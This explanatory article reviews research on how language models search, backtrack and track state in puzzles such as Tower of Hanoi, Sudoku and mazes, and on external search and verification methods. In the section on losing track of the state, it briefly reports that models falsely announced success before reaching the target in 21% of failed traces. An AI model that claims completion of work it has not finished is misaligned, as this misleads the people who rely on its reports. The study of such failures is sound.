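| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
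| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers across one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents over a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Roughly proportional to the number of blocks | 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 |

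A simulator checked every move and accepted any correct solution, however long. The reasoning models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude and R1 could use up to 64,000 tokens, and each model had 25 attempts at each size.

Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and then dropped to near zero. The models wrote longer reasoning for larger puzzles until accuracy was close to collapsing, then wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left. The decrease was most noticeable in o3-mini. Versions of Claude and DeepSeek without long reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning versions on the smallest puzzles, fell behind on medium ones and also scored zero on the largest.

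In another test, the prompt gave a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, so the models only had to carry it out. They failed at about the same sizes as before. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as evidence of a general weakness in following logical steps. It also suggests that search was not the main problem, at least on these two puzzles, because a model that has the method does not need to search.

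### What the critics objected to

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. A boat that holds three people cannot get six or more pairs across safely, so a model that correctly said so would have scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases in a revised version of their paper, but noted that models had mostly failed from three pairs upwards, and the three-pair puzzle is solvable.

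Lawsen also objected that a full Tower of Hanoi solution soon becomes too long to write. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes roughly 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution 82,000, over the 64,000-token limit. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. The limit cannot explain the collapse at eight disks, where the solution needs only about 2,600 tokens.

For these smaller puzzles, Lawsen suggests that models decide to stop early. In one replication posted on Twitter, a model broke off its list "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain a short answer but not a wrong move, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first illegal move usually came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten.

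The most important objection for written search is that the Tower of Hanoi needs almost no search. Every other move shifts the smallest disk, always in the same direction around the three pegs. Between those moves, only one legal move leaves the smallest disk in place. Following this rule solves the puzzle for any number of disks without reaching a dead end. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves but doesn't make any decision harder.

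In Blocks World, the prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is NP-hard to find, but the checker accepted any solution. A program can find a nearly shortest solution in linear time. Lawsen argues that models may have wasted effort looking for the shortest one.

Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give reliable percentages. Printing all 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000 tokens. The programs show that the models could produce the method, as expected for a standard textbook exercise, but not whether they could carry it out for hundreds of moves by writing out each move, which is what Shojaee and colleagues had set out to test.

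### Solving the puzzle a few moves at a time

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both sides' claims on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model than any in the Apple study. To keep each answer short, they split the Tower of Hanoi into stages, giving the model the current position and asking for only the next few moves. They ran ten attempts at each size, and the model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more.

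This supports part of the original finding, since output length cannot be the cause. But small errors could still add up, because one mistake at any stage made the whole attempt fail. The test may also have made the task harder in one respect, because the model had to work out where it was in the pattern from the position alone, whereas in a single long list it can continue a pattern it has already started.

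The researchers also had two copies of the model take turns. The pair did worse and began to struggle at four disks. In most attempts, it made only legal moves but kept moving disks back and forth without solving the puzzle.

The results on River Crossing were very different. When a solution existed, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a boat that holds four people. It struggled most, and used the most tokens, with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three.

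A boat for four can repeatedly take two pairs across and bring one pair back. This never separates an actor from their agent, so every crossing is safe, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings and no search. A boat for three cannot carry two pairs, and few sequences of crossings work. On this puzzle, the model did better when the solution was long but repetitive than when it was much shorter, which is the opposite of what we would expect if length were the limit.

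### How small errors become a collapse

Errors at single steps compound, as the retrieval errors in plain search transcripts did. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake, it gets T steps in a row right with probability pᵀ. With p = 99.9%, that is about 37% for 1,000 steps and less than 0.005% for 10,000.

Under the formula, a steady error rate looks like a sudden collapse, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which fits an accuracy of about 99.3% per move. At that accuracy, it would solve 43% of puzzles with seven disks, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten, and R1 did collapse at nine. On this account, halving the error rate lets a model handle only one more disk.

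Random token sampling does not cause these errors. When Shojaee and colleagues made R1 always pick its most probable token, its accuracy collapsed at eight disks, one fewer than with sampling.

But the formula leaves out two things. Models can notice and correct mistakes, as Lawsen points out, so only uncorrected errors matter. The error rate also changes with the size of the puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with ten disks, but before move 50 with twelve. The opening moves follow the same kind of pattern in both puzzles, so a fixed chance of error per move would not make the longer puzzle go wrong sooner.

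### Losing track of the state

Errors may also become more likely as a trace gets longer, because the model has to find the current state in more text. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested this in their ICML paper, *The Deterministic Horizon*. In their main puzzle, the model has to put a row of 8, 12 or 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbours. The number of swaps in the shortest solution, which they call depth, ranged from 1 to 60.

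In November 2024's version of GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78% at depth 10 to 34% at depth 30, and to below 10% beyond depth 50. The researchers describe the decline with an error rate that rises with each step. With the values they fitted to GPT-4o, the chance of getting through d steps without an error is at most about

exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²).

The first term comes from a constant error rate of 2% per step, and the second from a rate that grows by 0.1 percentage points each step. At depth 30, the formula gives 35%, while the constant rate alone would give 55%. The researchers chose these values to fit the GPT-4o results, so the formula describes the decline, but its close match does not independently confirm the explanation.

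This puzzle, like the Tower of Hanoi, needs no search. Swapping any two neighbours that are out of order relative to the target brings the row one step closer to it, so there are no dead ends. The test measures how long a model can keep an accurate record of a changing row.

In one typical mistake, the row was 1, 3, 4, 2, 5 and the model chose to swap the second and third items. The result should have been 1, 4, 3, 2, 5, but the model wrote 1, 4, 2, 3, 5 and continued from there. Misplaced items like this accounted for 35% of failures across 2,847 failed traces from all the tasks in the study. In another 27%, the model chose a sensible operation but applied it wrongly, and in 21% it announced success before reaching the target. Looping accounted for 11%, rising from 5% in the shortest problems to 14% in the longest. An error was nearly three times as likely right after another error (8.9%)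 as after a correct step (3.1%).

Guo and colleagues tested twelve models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, o3 and o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The table gives scores for five of them on puzzles deeper than 20 swaps.

| Model | Solved by writing out the steps | Solved with a search tool | Depth at which accuracy falls to 50% |
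|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.3% | 89.7% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.8% | 93.6% | 27 |
| o3 | 38.4% | 92.8% | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.7% | 93.1% | 29 |
| o3-mini | 42.1% | 94.2% | 31 |

The tool was a program that finds the shortest solution by itself. The model only had to pass it the two rows and report the answer, so the remaining errors are mostly formatting and copying mistakes. A less reliable program would help less, so this gain is the most a tool could offer.

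Three other kinds of help made little difference. Telling the model how many steps the shortest solution takes added about six percentage points on average, and encouraging it to reason longer added about one. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 worked solutions of the shortest length also added about one point.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the limit comes from the transformer architecture, but their evidence is thin. Their training experiment used one small model. Their theory puts the capacity of attention far above what the puzzle requires, so they have to attribute the limit to a loss of accuracy, which they inferred from the same results. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction also shows that a transformer can have weights that track a Turing machine's tape for as long as the context lasts.

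Guo and colleagues ran the reasoning models at medium effort and acknowledge that the resulting figures are lower bounds. A cap of 8,192 visible tokens may also have cut off some of the longest answers. The newest model in the study, Opus 4.5, dates from November 2025.

### More reasoning, more puzzles solved

Newer models can be set to reason for much longer, which has made a large difference on puzzles that require search. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested 51 models on 300 logic puzzles of 20 kinds, including Sudoku and less familiar Japanese types. In one mode, the model gave a single complete answer. In the other, it made moves on a board over many turns and could use a rule checker to find which rule it had broken and where.

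The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at different effort settings show the gain from longer reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Single answer, 300 puzzles | With the board and rule checker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33% | 0% of 30 puzzles |
| Low | 2.3% | 10.0% of 30 |
| Medium | 9.3% | 23.3% of 30 |
| High | 20.7% | 36.7% of 30 |
| Highest | 27.0% | 56.0% of 84 |

The two columns are not directly comparable because the tool-using runs covered fewer puzzles. On the same 84 puzzles, GPT-5.2 at its highest setting solved 20.2% with a single answer and 56.0% with the tools. The leaderboard from Approximate Labs, the company that made the benchmark, lists the same top scores for GPT-5.2, along with 27.3% and 33.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking. All of these models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

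Even in the single-answer column, the score at the highest setting probably understates what the model can do. About 35% of requests at that setting failed before returning anything, all after one to four hours, which suggests a time limit on the server. About 42% of the returned answers were correct, though the failed requests may well have been for harder puzzles.

Tools helped most when the model did not reason at length. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking solved 0.3% of the puzzles when it gave a single answer, and 30.0% of the 30 puzzles it tried with the board program. Much of that gain cannot count as search in text alone, because the program kept track of the board, found the mistakes and could reset the puzzle to its starting position.

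Waugh also found that the number of moves in a puzzle's solution explained only about 9% of the variation in solve rates. How far a standard compression program could shrink the list of moves explained about 39%, and puzzles whose solutions shrank well were easier. Such solutions contain repeated patterns, as in the Tower of Hanoi or the boat puzzle with 100 pairs. All these scores come from single runs, so the differences between similar models mean little.

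### From zero to two-thirds in six months

Sudoku-Extreme is a set of very hard Sudokus with about 56 empty cells each, chosen because they need long chains of deduction. Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) used it in *Lattice Deduction Transformers* mainly to test a small network with search built into its design, but they also ran commercial models on it for comparison.

In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 each tried 200 of these Sudokus, 200 large mazes and 200 Snowflake Sudokus, a variant in which each hexagon of six cells must hold the digits 1 to 6. They solved none of them. In October, the researchers tried three newer models on 50 puzzles of each type. Each model ran at high reasoning effort and could use up to 100,000 tokens and one hour per puzzle.

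| October 2026, 50 puzzles per type | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme solved | 54% | 68% | 44% |
| Average tokens per puzzle | 50,794 | 28,336 | 18,797 |
| Average cost per puzzle | $1.02 | $1.42 | $0.19 |
| Snowflake Sudoku solved | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Average tokens per puzzle | 3,797 | 2,303 | 2,447 |
| Average cost per puzzle | $0.08 | $0.13 | $0.03 |
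| Mazes solved | 26% | 26% | 12% |
| Average tokens per puzzle | 14,319 | 11,906 | 11,457 |
| Average cost per puzzle | $0.29 | $0.60 | $0.12 |

The two rounds are only roughly comparable. The October sample was a quarter the size of April's, so a score like Astra's 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The Snowflake puzzles came from a different version of the generator. The April set used one fixed layout for each size and included puzzles with extra digits filled in, while every October puzzle had its own layout and needed more than the two simplest deduction rules.

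The April scores of zero also look suspicious. In March, GPT-5.2 had solved a third of the ordinary Sudokus in Pencil Puzzle Bench, yet three models of similar or later date solved no Snowflake Sudokus. The way the researchers ran the test, which they describe in much less detail for April than for October, may have caused some of the failures. On Sudoku-Extreme itself, the rise from zero to between 44% and 68% is too large to be due to the change of sample.

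In several of the October failures, the model ran out of tokens or time. Claude Opus 5.5 hit the token cap on 14 of its 50 Sudokus, and six of Astra's requests and 11 of Sol's ended in an error from the provider, some after up to 52 minutes. Excluding these puzzles raises the scores to 75% for Opus 5.5, 77% for Astra and 56% for Sol, although the unfinished puzzles were probably harder than average. Models in the 2025 study wrote less as puzzles became too hard for them, but Opus 5.5 kept writing until it reached the cap, so a higher cap might have raised its score.

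The wrong answers are better evidence of how well the models searched. Sol submitted 12 grids that broke a row, column or box rule, compared with four from Astra and three from Opus 5.5. Checking 27 groups of nine digits is enough to find such a mistake. A search program could not submit a grid like this, because it rejects a conflicting digit as soon as it tries it.

Sol had the lowest cost per solved Sudoku, although it was not the most accurate model. Dividing the average cost by the solve rate gives $0.43 per solved puzzle for Sol, $1.89 for Opus 5.5 and $2.09 for Astra.

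### Tokens and what they rule out

Astra solved more of the Sudokus than Opus 5.5 with little more than half the tokens. A theorem in Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026), in *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, helps to explain how this can happen. If the best solution could be any of N equally likely candidates, and the search has so far gathered I bits of information about which one it is, then

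P(finding it) ≤ (I + 1) / log₂ N.

With a million candidates, log₂ N is about 20, so a 50% chance of success requires about nine bits of information. A deduction that rules out half the candidates supplies one bit, while trying a single candidate and finding it wrong supplies almost none. As puzzles grow, a model can therefore maintain its success rate either by writing more or by ruling out more candidates with each token.

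Long reasoning on Sudoku can do both. Astra's token count may also leave out some of the work, since Astra is a looped model.

A model that writes no reasoning fails to solve these puzzles, at least at small scale. Davis and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-0.8B on 1,000 Sudokus to output the finished grid directly. It was right 98.6% of the time with one randomly chosen cell blank, 55.9% with 16 blank and 8.7% with 32. It solved none of 256 real Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, with 32 attempts at each.

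### Finding a path, but not the shortest

The mazes were the hardest of the three types for the October models. Each maze is a 30-by-30 grid in which the shortest route from start to goal takes at least 110 steps, and only a shortest route counts as a solution. The most common mistake, which each model made 14 to 21 times, was to give a valid route that was too long. If any valid route counted, Opus 5.5 and Astra would each have solved at least 27 of the 50 mazes instead of 13, and Sol at least 20 instead of 6.

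A search for any route can stop at the first one it finds. Showing that a route is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one, much as proving a formula unsatisfiable means ruling out every assignment of its variables. The standard method is breadth-first search, which labels each cell with its distance from the start. It never backtracks, but it has to reach every cell that is closer to the start than the goal is.

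The models had enough tokens to use that method. A maze has at most 900 cells, so at ten tokens per label the whole record would take about 9,000 tokens. The models wrote 11,000 to 14,000 tokens on average and were allowed up to 100,000. They therefore probably explored a few promising routes and settled for one, instead of working through the maze systematically.

The next most common failure was a malformed grid. This accounted for 16 to 18 of each model's answers, almost always because one row had 29 characters instead of 30. The model has to copy the entire maze to mark its route, so a single dropped character makes the answer wrong regardless of the route chosen.

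## What does a real backtracking mechanism add?

A model that searches only in text relies on next-token prediction to choose moves, store states, copy them back and check the result. Ordinary software can take over any of these jobs. It can delete a failed branch from the context, hold the search tree, check each step, or run the whole search after the model has described the problem. A backtracking program guarantees an exact return to earlier states, memory that grows only with the depth of the search, and a "no solution" answer that users can trust, and each kind of help restores some of these guarantees.

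### Deleting a finished branch

Rollback removes an abandoned branch from the context, so that generation resumes from an earlier state. PENCIL, the method of Yang and colleagues, does this with three marker tokens that the model learns to write. A "call" marker opens a piece of working, a "separator" marker ends the working and introduces its result, and a "return" marker closes the result. Whenever the model writes a return marker, the software applies one rule:

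context, call, working, separator, answer, return → context, answer.

The software removes the working and the markers, and the model continues generating from the shorter text. The software matches each return marker with the nearest separator before it and the nearest call marker before that, so one piece of working can contain others, like nested function calls in a programming language.

A small formula with two-part conditions shows the effect. The conditions are "not a, or b", "not a, or not b", and "a, or c".

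| Branch | Working between the markers | Left in the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| a is true | b must be true; b must be false; conflict | The formula and "a true: fails" |
| a is false | c must be true; every condition holds | The formula, "a true: fails" and "a false: works" |

The rule saves only a few words in this example, but in a larger formula "fails" replaces everything the model wrote below that branch, which may be thousands of tokens. The model never needs more text than the current path and a short verdict for each finished alternative along it, which is almost exactly what a search program keeps on its stack. The return is also exact, because the text before the call marker never changes.

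The rule cut the longest ten-variable 3-SAT sequence by about 82%. It saved far more on QBF, a harder relative of SAT in which the formula has to be satisfiable for every value of some variables. To confirm that "for some a and every b, there is a c that makes the formula true", a search has to succeed for both values of b, so it cannot stop at its first success. With ten variables, the longest QBF sequence fell from 151,661 tokens to 649.

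Yang and colleagues trained transformers with about 11 million parameters and a 2,048-token window on 3-SAT and QBF. At ten variables, PENCIL gave the right verdict on all 100 test formulas of each type. The same network with an ordinary chain of thought was right on 50% of the 3-SAT formulas, no better than guessing. For QBF, the paper reports its score as 73% in a table and 61% in the text. The ordinary model lost any text that did not fit in the window, so the experiment mostly measures the effect of running out of room. On smaller QBF problems with an unlimited window, both methods could reach top accuracy, but PENCIL needed less training computation to do so.

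An answer can also contain a new call, which lets the model replace a question with a simpler one. Yang and colleagues used this on five-house zebra puzzles that ask who owns the fish. A 25-million-parameter model solved 97% of these puzzles with PENCIL and 25% without it, while guessing would score 20%. The longest text shrank from 151,192 tokens to 7,705 with the basic rule, and to 3,335 when the model could also replace questions with simpler ones.

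They also prove that if a Turing machine solves a problem in T steps using S tape cells, a fixed transformer with PENCIL can solve it using on the order of T tokens and a context length on the order of S. The model periodically writes out the machine's current state and deletes the text before it. Doing this after every step would multiply the work by S, so the model waits until the text is more than twice as long as the state it would write, which limits the added work to a constant factor. Li and Wang's original queue keeps the context equally short but can need on the order of T × S tokens.

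PENCIL reduces the compute per token because the model has less text to attend to, but the search takes as many tokens as before. If the model wrongly marks a branch as failed, the mistake is permanent because the working has been deleted and can't be checked. On ten-variable 3-SAT, 83% of PENCIL's reasoning steps matched the correct trace. Every verdict was still right, but a yes-or-no verdict can be right even when many steps are wrong.

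### What to remember about a failure

Deleting a failed branch without recording that it failed can lead the model to repeat the mistake. The rollback restores the context to what it was before the failed move, so the model gives every move the same probability as before. If the failed move had a 90% probability, the model will need ten tries on average to choose a different one. A search program avoids this by recording each move it has tried.

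Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, tested rollback with and without a reminder. Their models can add a step, give a final answer, or return to a numbered earlier step. When a model returns to a step, the software deletes the text after it. In one version, the software then inserts a short note that summarizes the deleted branch and explains why it failed. The training examples came from the models' own failed attempts, which an exact checker labelled and the software turned into demonstrations of returning to the last good step.

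On a mixed set of 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, Qwen3-4B solved 82% with the notes, compared with 65% after training on correct solutions only. This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment on mathematical traces, in which removing a failed branch entirely helped more than replacing it with a summary. The difference may come from the number of options. A model resuming a mathematical argument has many ways to continue and will seldom repeat itself by chance, while a small Sudoku offers few moves and the model may strongly prefer one of them. Beresnev and colleagues did not test keeping the full text of the failed branch, so their result supports using a note rather than keeping no record of the branch, but it doesn't show whether a note works better than an ordinary written search.

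Their cleanest test of recovery used a network of points. The prompt listed only the exits from the current point, so the model might not discover that a legal move was a mistake until several moves later. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, reached the goal in 76.5% of cases after training on failures and in 3.8% after training only on correct paths. When it backtracked, it returned to the exact choice that had caused the failure about 48% of the time.

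The gains on other tasks had less to do with backtracking. On block-rearranging problems, training on failures raised the solve rate from 29% to 50%. But backtracking helped with just over 11% of the nearly 700 problems that only the model trained on failures solved. The extra training examples probably account for most of the rest. On Sudoku, tripling the training on failed branches made backtracking more accurate but usually lowered the solve rate of the models that had learned through repeated exploration.

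Self-Backtracking also gains little from the rollback itself. In *Step Back to Leap Forward*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues trained Llama models on correct Countdown solutions and on correct beginnings followed by one wrong move and a "backtrack" token. The training loss excluded the wrong move, so the model learned to flag mistakes without learning to make them. At test time, the software draws N samples, removes the last step from some of those that end in the token, and samples again from there. It can repeat this several times before returning the candidate the model gives the highest probability.

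| Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, new targets | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Trained on solutions, one answer | 28.9% |
| Best of 8 samples, chosen by a learned scorer | 40.7% |
| Best of 32 samples, chosen by a learned scorer | 27.0% |
| Self-Backtracking, 32 samples, no rollback | 72.1% |
| Self-Backtracking, 32 samples, one round of rollback | 73.8% |

Going back a step added less than two points. Almost all the improvement came from discarding the flagged samples, so the token worked mainly as a verifier inside the model. The comparison is also unfair to best-of-n, because its learned scorer did worse the more wrong answers it had to choose from, and an exact check could have replaced it.

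### Numbering the states

*LinTree* (Kang, Teh and Lee, 2026) keeps every failed branch in the text but makes each return to an earlier state explicit. In an ordinary search transcript, each line gives a move and the resulting state, and the model has to infer which earlier state the move started from. LinTree numbers the states and names the starting state on every line, as in "from state 1, move left, giving state 3".

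The researchers trained Qwen3-0.6B to search with and without these numbers, first on transcripts and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded short, correct searches. For comparison, they trained the same model to score single moves for an outside program, which always tried the best-scoring move next and updated the state with ordinary code. The table gives the share of problems solved, with the average number of states tried in brackets.

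| | Written search, no numbers | Written search, numbered states | Outside program, model as scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging blocks | 97.3% (8.3) | 100% (7.3) | 99.8% (8.6) |
| Finding a way through a grid | 94.9% (14.8) | 100% (14.3) | 100% (17.0) |
| Sokoban with two boxes | 85.9% (63.5) | 89.6% (52.8) | 99.1% (64.1) |

Without numbers, the written searches solved fewer problems than the outside program. When numbers were added, they matched or slightly beat it on the two easier tasks. On Sokoban, they matched it only when software blocked illegal moves, which raised their score to 98.9%. The model had trouble working out what each Sokoban move did, whereas the outside program used ordinary code for this.

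Part of the benefit came after the search, when the model had to extract the solution path from its own transcript. Based on Kang and colleagues' failure counts, the Sokoban model found a solution but reported it wrongly on about 10% of puzzles without numbers and about 5% with them.

In all three tasks, the outside program tried 17% to 19% more states than the numbered search that matched its accuracy. It scored each move without any record of earlier attempts, so repeated failures in one corner of the grid could not steer it away from that corner. A model with the history in its context can use those failures to choose where to search next, much as clause learning lets a 3-SAT solver avoid repeating a conflict. Phua and colleagues improved their models by hiding history, but those models were deciding whether to continue from the current state, which doesn't depend on how they reached it.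 Failures elsewhere are relevant when a model chooses which state to try next.

*TSLM* also marks branches with special tokens and trains the model on complete search trees, including failed branches. The model can extend several branches within one generation without recomputing their shared prefix.

Numbering the states lets the model refer back to an earlier one, but it saves no memory because the transcript still grows with every state tried. Rolling back and leaving a note saves memory but discards the details of the failed branch. Which is better depends on how much the model can learn from a failure about other branches, and whether the whole search fits in the context window.

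### A program that steers the model

Tree of Thoughts popularized running search outside the language model in 2023. In this method, ordinary code stores the model's partial solutions and chooses which to extend. On the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24, GPT-4 solved 4% of puzzles with a chain of thought and 74% with Tree of Thoughts. Because the code stores the tree, the context window doesn't limit the tree's size.

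The size of the search tree is a problem, because a tree with four continuations at each step has 1,364 nodes in its first five levels. A search limited to 1,000 nodes stops before completing the fifth level, while a long solution may have dozens of steps. Systems then commonly pick the best partial solution and let the model finish it in one pass, without checking the later steps.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth*, address this by limiting how many partial solutions the program keeps at each depth. Suppose the limit is eight and the level for step 10 is full. The program may then extend those eight or anything deeper, but nothing shallower. With a limit of W, a maximum depth of D and N finished answers, the tree has at most

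W × D + N

nodes, which is 336 for eight partial solutions, 40 steps and 16 answers. The price is that the search can no longer undo a mistake made before the deepest full level. An optional rule softens this by deleting the relatives of each finished answer, which frees space for different beginnings. The search is still incomplete, since the program never tries most of the tree.

They tested the method on competition mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, with Qwen3-14B as both solver and verifier.

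| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 31.5% | Not reported |
| Best of 16 | 38.8% | 36,400 |
| Beam search | 40.7% | 47,900 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 41.2% | 115,400 |
| Width-limited tree search | 45.7% | 29,700 |

Standard Monte Carlo tree search used about three times as many tokens as best-of-n to gain two points. The width-limited version did better with fewer tokens, partly because it stopped once several finished answers agreed. The token counts cover only the solver's work. A method that judges every step calls the verifier far more often than one that judges only finished answers, so the saving in total computation may be smaller or absent.

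Xu and colleagues report that 59 of 60 solved cases from the 2024 AIME involved backtracking. This is weak evidence that backtracking helps, because any search that keeps several partial solutions often switches between them. Stronger evidence is that in 10 of those cases the search completed a wrong answer before finding the right one, though best-of-n can also recover from a wrong sample by drawing another.

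Extra search can lower accuracy. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) tested the search method of AlphaZero, a game-playing program, on a fine-tuned Llama2-7B. Each round of the search follows promising moves to an unexplored state, scores it with a trained network and passes the score back up the tree. At the end, the program favours the moves it has visited most. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, accuracy was 56.0% with up to 2,000 tokens, 56.7% with 6,000 to 8,000, and 53.6% with 16,000 to 18,000. Best-of-n scored 53.4% with 3,500 tokens.

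The search had spent too much of its budget on a few candidates that looked good early. Sequential halving corrects this by giving the candidates at the top of the tree an equal number of rounds before it drops any. With eight candidates and 24 rounds, each candidate gets one round, the best four get two more each, and the best two get another four each. This raised accuracy on the word problems to 58.4% at the largest budget. On the Game of 24, the largest budget gave 82.9% with the standard search and 85.3% with sequential halving, compared with 54.1% for best-of-n at a smaller budget. Tree search therefore helped much more on the number game, where a partial solution is a short list of numbers, than on the word problems.

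### What a weak verifier costs

An outside program can store states perfectly and still discard the wrong ones, because it depends on a verifier to compare them. Xu and colleagues measured how much the verifier matters by running every method with two of them, a model trained to score reasoning steps and Llama-3.1-8B judging its own work. A single attempt by Llama scored 39.6% on average.

| Method | Gain over one attempt, trained verifier | Gain over one attempt, Llama as verifier |
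|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 14.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Beam search | 17.3 | 2.8 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 16.5 | 2.5 |
| Width-limited tree search | 22.8 | 5.5 |

Replacing the trained verifier with Llama lowered every method's score by 14 to 17 points, while the gap between the best and worst search methods was only about eight points with the trained verifier and five with Llama. With Llama as the verifier, drawing sixteen answers was hardly better than drawing one.

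More computation cannot fully make up for a verifier that passes wrong answers. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, the verifier passes every right answer, and it passes a wrong one with probability e. If the search stops at the first answer that passes, that answer is right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)e).

With p = 1% and e = 5%, this is about 17%. The formula does not include the number of attempts, so a larger budget only makes it more likely that some answer will pass. Reaching 90% would require an error rate of about 0.1%. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that further sampling reduces random variation but does not change a systematic error that all the samples share.

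A program that wrongly rejects a sound state makes its search incomplete, so it cannot conclude that no solution exists. It can still return exactly to any state it has kept.

### Exact checkers and solvers

For some tasks, ordinary software can replace the learned verifier. *LogicTrack* (2026) uses formal logic solvers to check each reasoning step. If a step scores too low, the model regenerates it up to twice. If both attempts fail, the system accepts the highest-scoring candidate and moves on, so the search always makes progress but can accept bad steps.

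Proof assistants such as Lean accept a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a mistake by the model can waste time but cannot end up in a finished proof. A failed search does not show that the theorem is false, since the model may not have proposed the right step. Someone also has to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

A solver also does the searching, so the model only has to state the problem correctly. An SMT solver, for example, determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. When a 3-SAT solver reports that a formula has no solution, it has ruled out every setting of the variables. In the row-sorting puzzles of Guo and colleagues, where the search program was already written, leaving the search to that program raised scores to about 90% or more.

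Writing the program is harder when the problem is unfamiliar. *Codoku* (Li, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) tests this with Python programs that have missing variables, numbers and operators. The completed program must have a prescribed structure, use each listed constant a set number of times, follow a given path when it runs, and return a given value. A toy puzzle with eight blanks has 16,200 possible fillings, of which six work. The small puzzles in the test average 59 blanks and about 10⁷² possible fillings, and the large ones average 366 blanks and about 10⁵⁴⁰.

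The models worked as agents that could write and run any code, including their own search programs. They also had an exact checker that reported the first rule an attempt broke. Each model could use up to an hour, $15 and 128 requests per puzzle.

| Puzzles solved, 100 of each size | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 77% | 62% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67% | 53% | 54% |
| GLM 5.3 | 50% | 22% | 12% |
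| Kimi K3 | 48% | 28% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39% | 29% | 22% |

The results show that perfect memory and a perfect checker are not enough, although newer models have since replaced the two strongest ones tested. Most unsuccessful runs hit one of the three limits, but doubling all three for GPT-5.6 Sol on the large puzzles led to only eight more solutions. Claude Opus 5 typically took 19 minutes to solve a large puzzle, at a cost of $4.77.

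Li and colleagues classified the strategies in the successful runs by searching for keywords. The agents almost never filled in all the blanks at once. Depending on the model and puzzle size, they worked out values algebraically from the required path and result in 14% to 67% of runs, and used an SMT solver in up to 15%. In the runs that the researchers read, any agents that searched had first narrowed the possible values to small sets, and they used a program to go through only those.

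The solver's guarantee applies only to the problem as the model wrote it down. If the model leaves out a condition, the solver may return a filling that breaks the rules, and the checker will catch it. If the model adds a condition that isn't in the puzzle, the solver may correctly report that the model's version has no solution, and a checker for finished answers has nothing to check. Every Codoku puzzle has a solution, so the benchmark does not show how often agents make this second mistake.

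### Small networks that guess and start again

Of these searches, the ones that use the least compute run inside networks that are not language models. A recursive reasoner is a small network that repeatedly updates its hidden state until it settles on an answer, such as a completed Sudoku. If that answer is wrong, running the network longer often changes nothing, because each update leads back to the same state.

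*Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that resembles a Sudoku player's guessing. The program finds the cells where the network is least sure, writes an alternative digit into one of them as if it were a given digit, and restarts the network from its original hidden state. It ranks the results by how well they agree with the guesses and the given digits, keeps the best few, and adds another guess to each. If this fails, it gives the network an equivalent version of the puzzle and translates the answer back.

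On Sudoku-Extreme, the network alone solved 86.0% of puzzles, and adding search raised this to 99.70%. With an exact checker to recognise correct answers, it reached 99.94%. GPT-6 Astra solved 68% of a small sample from the same set by writing out its reasoning. On hard mazes, search raised the network's score from 91.6% to 99.1% without a checker.

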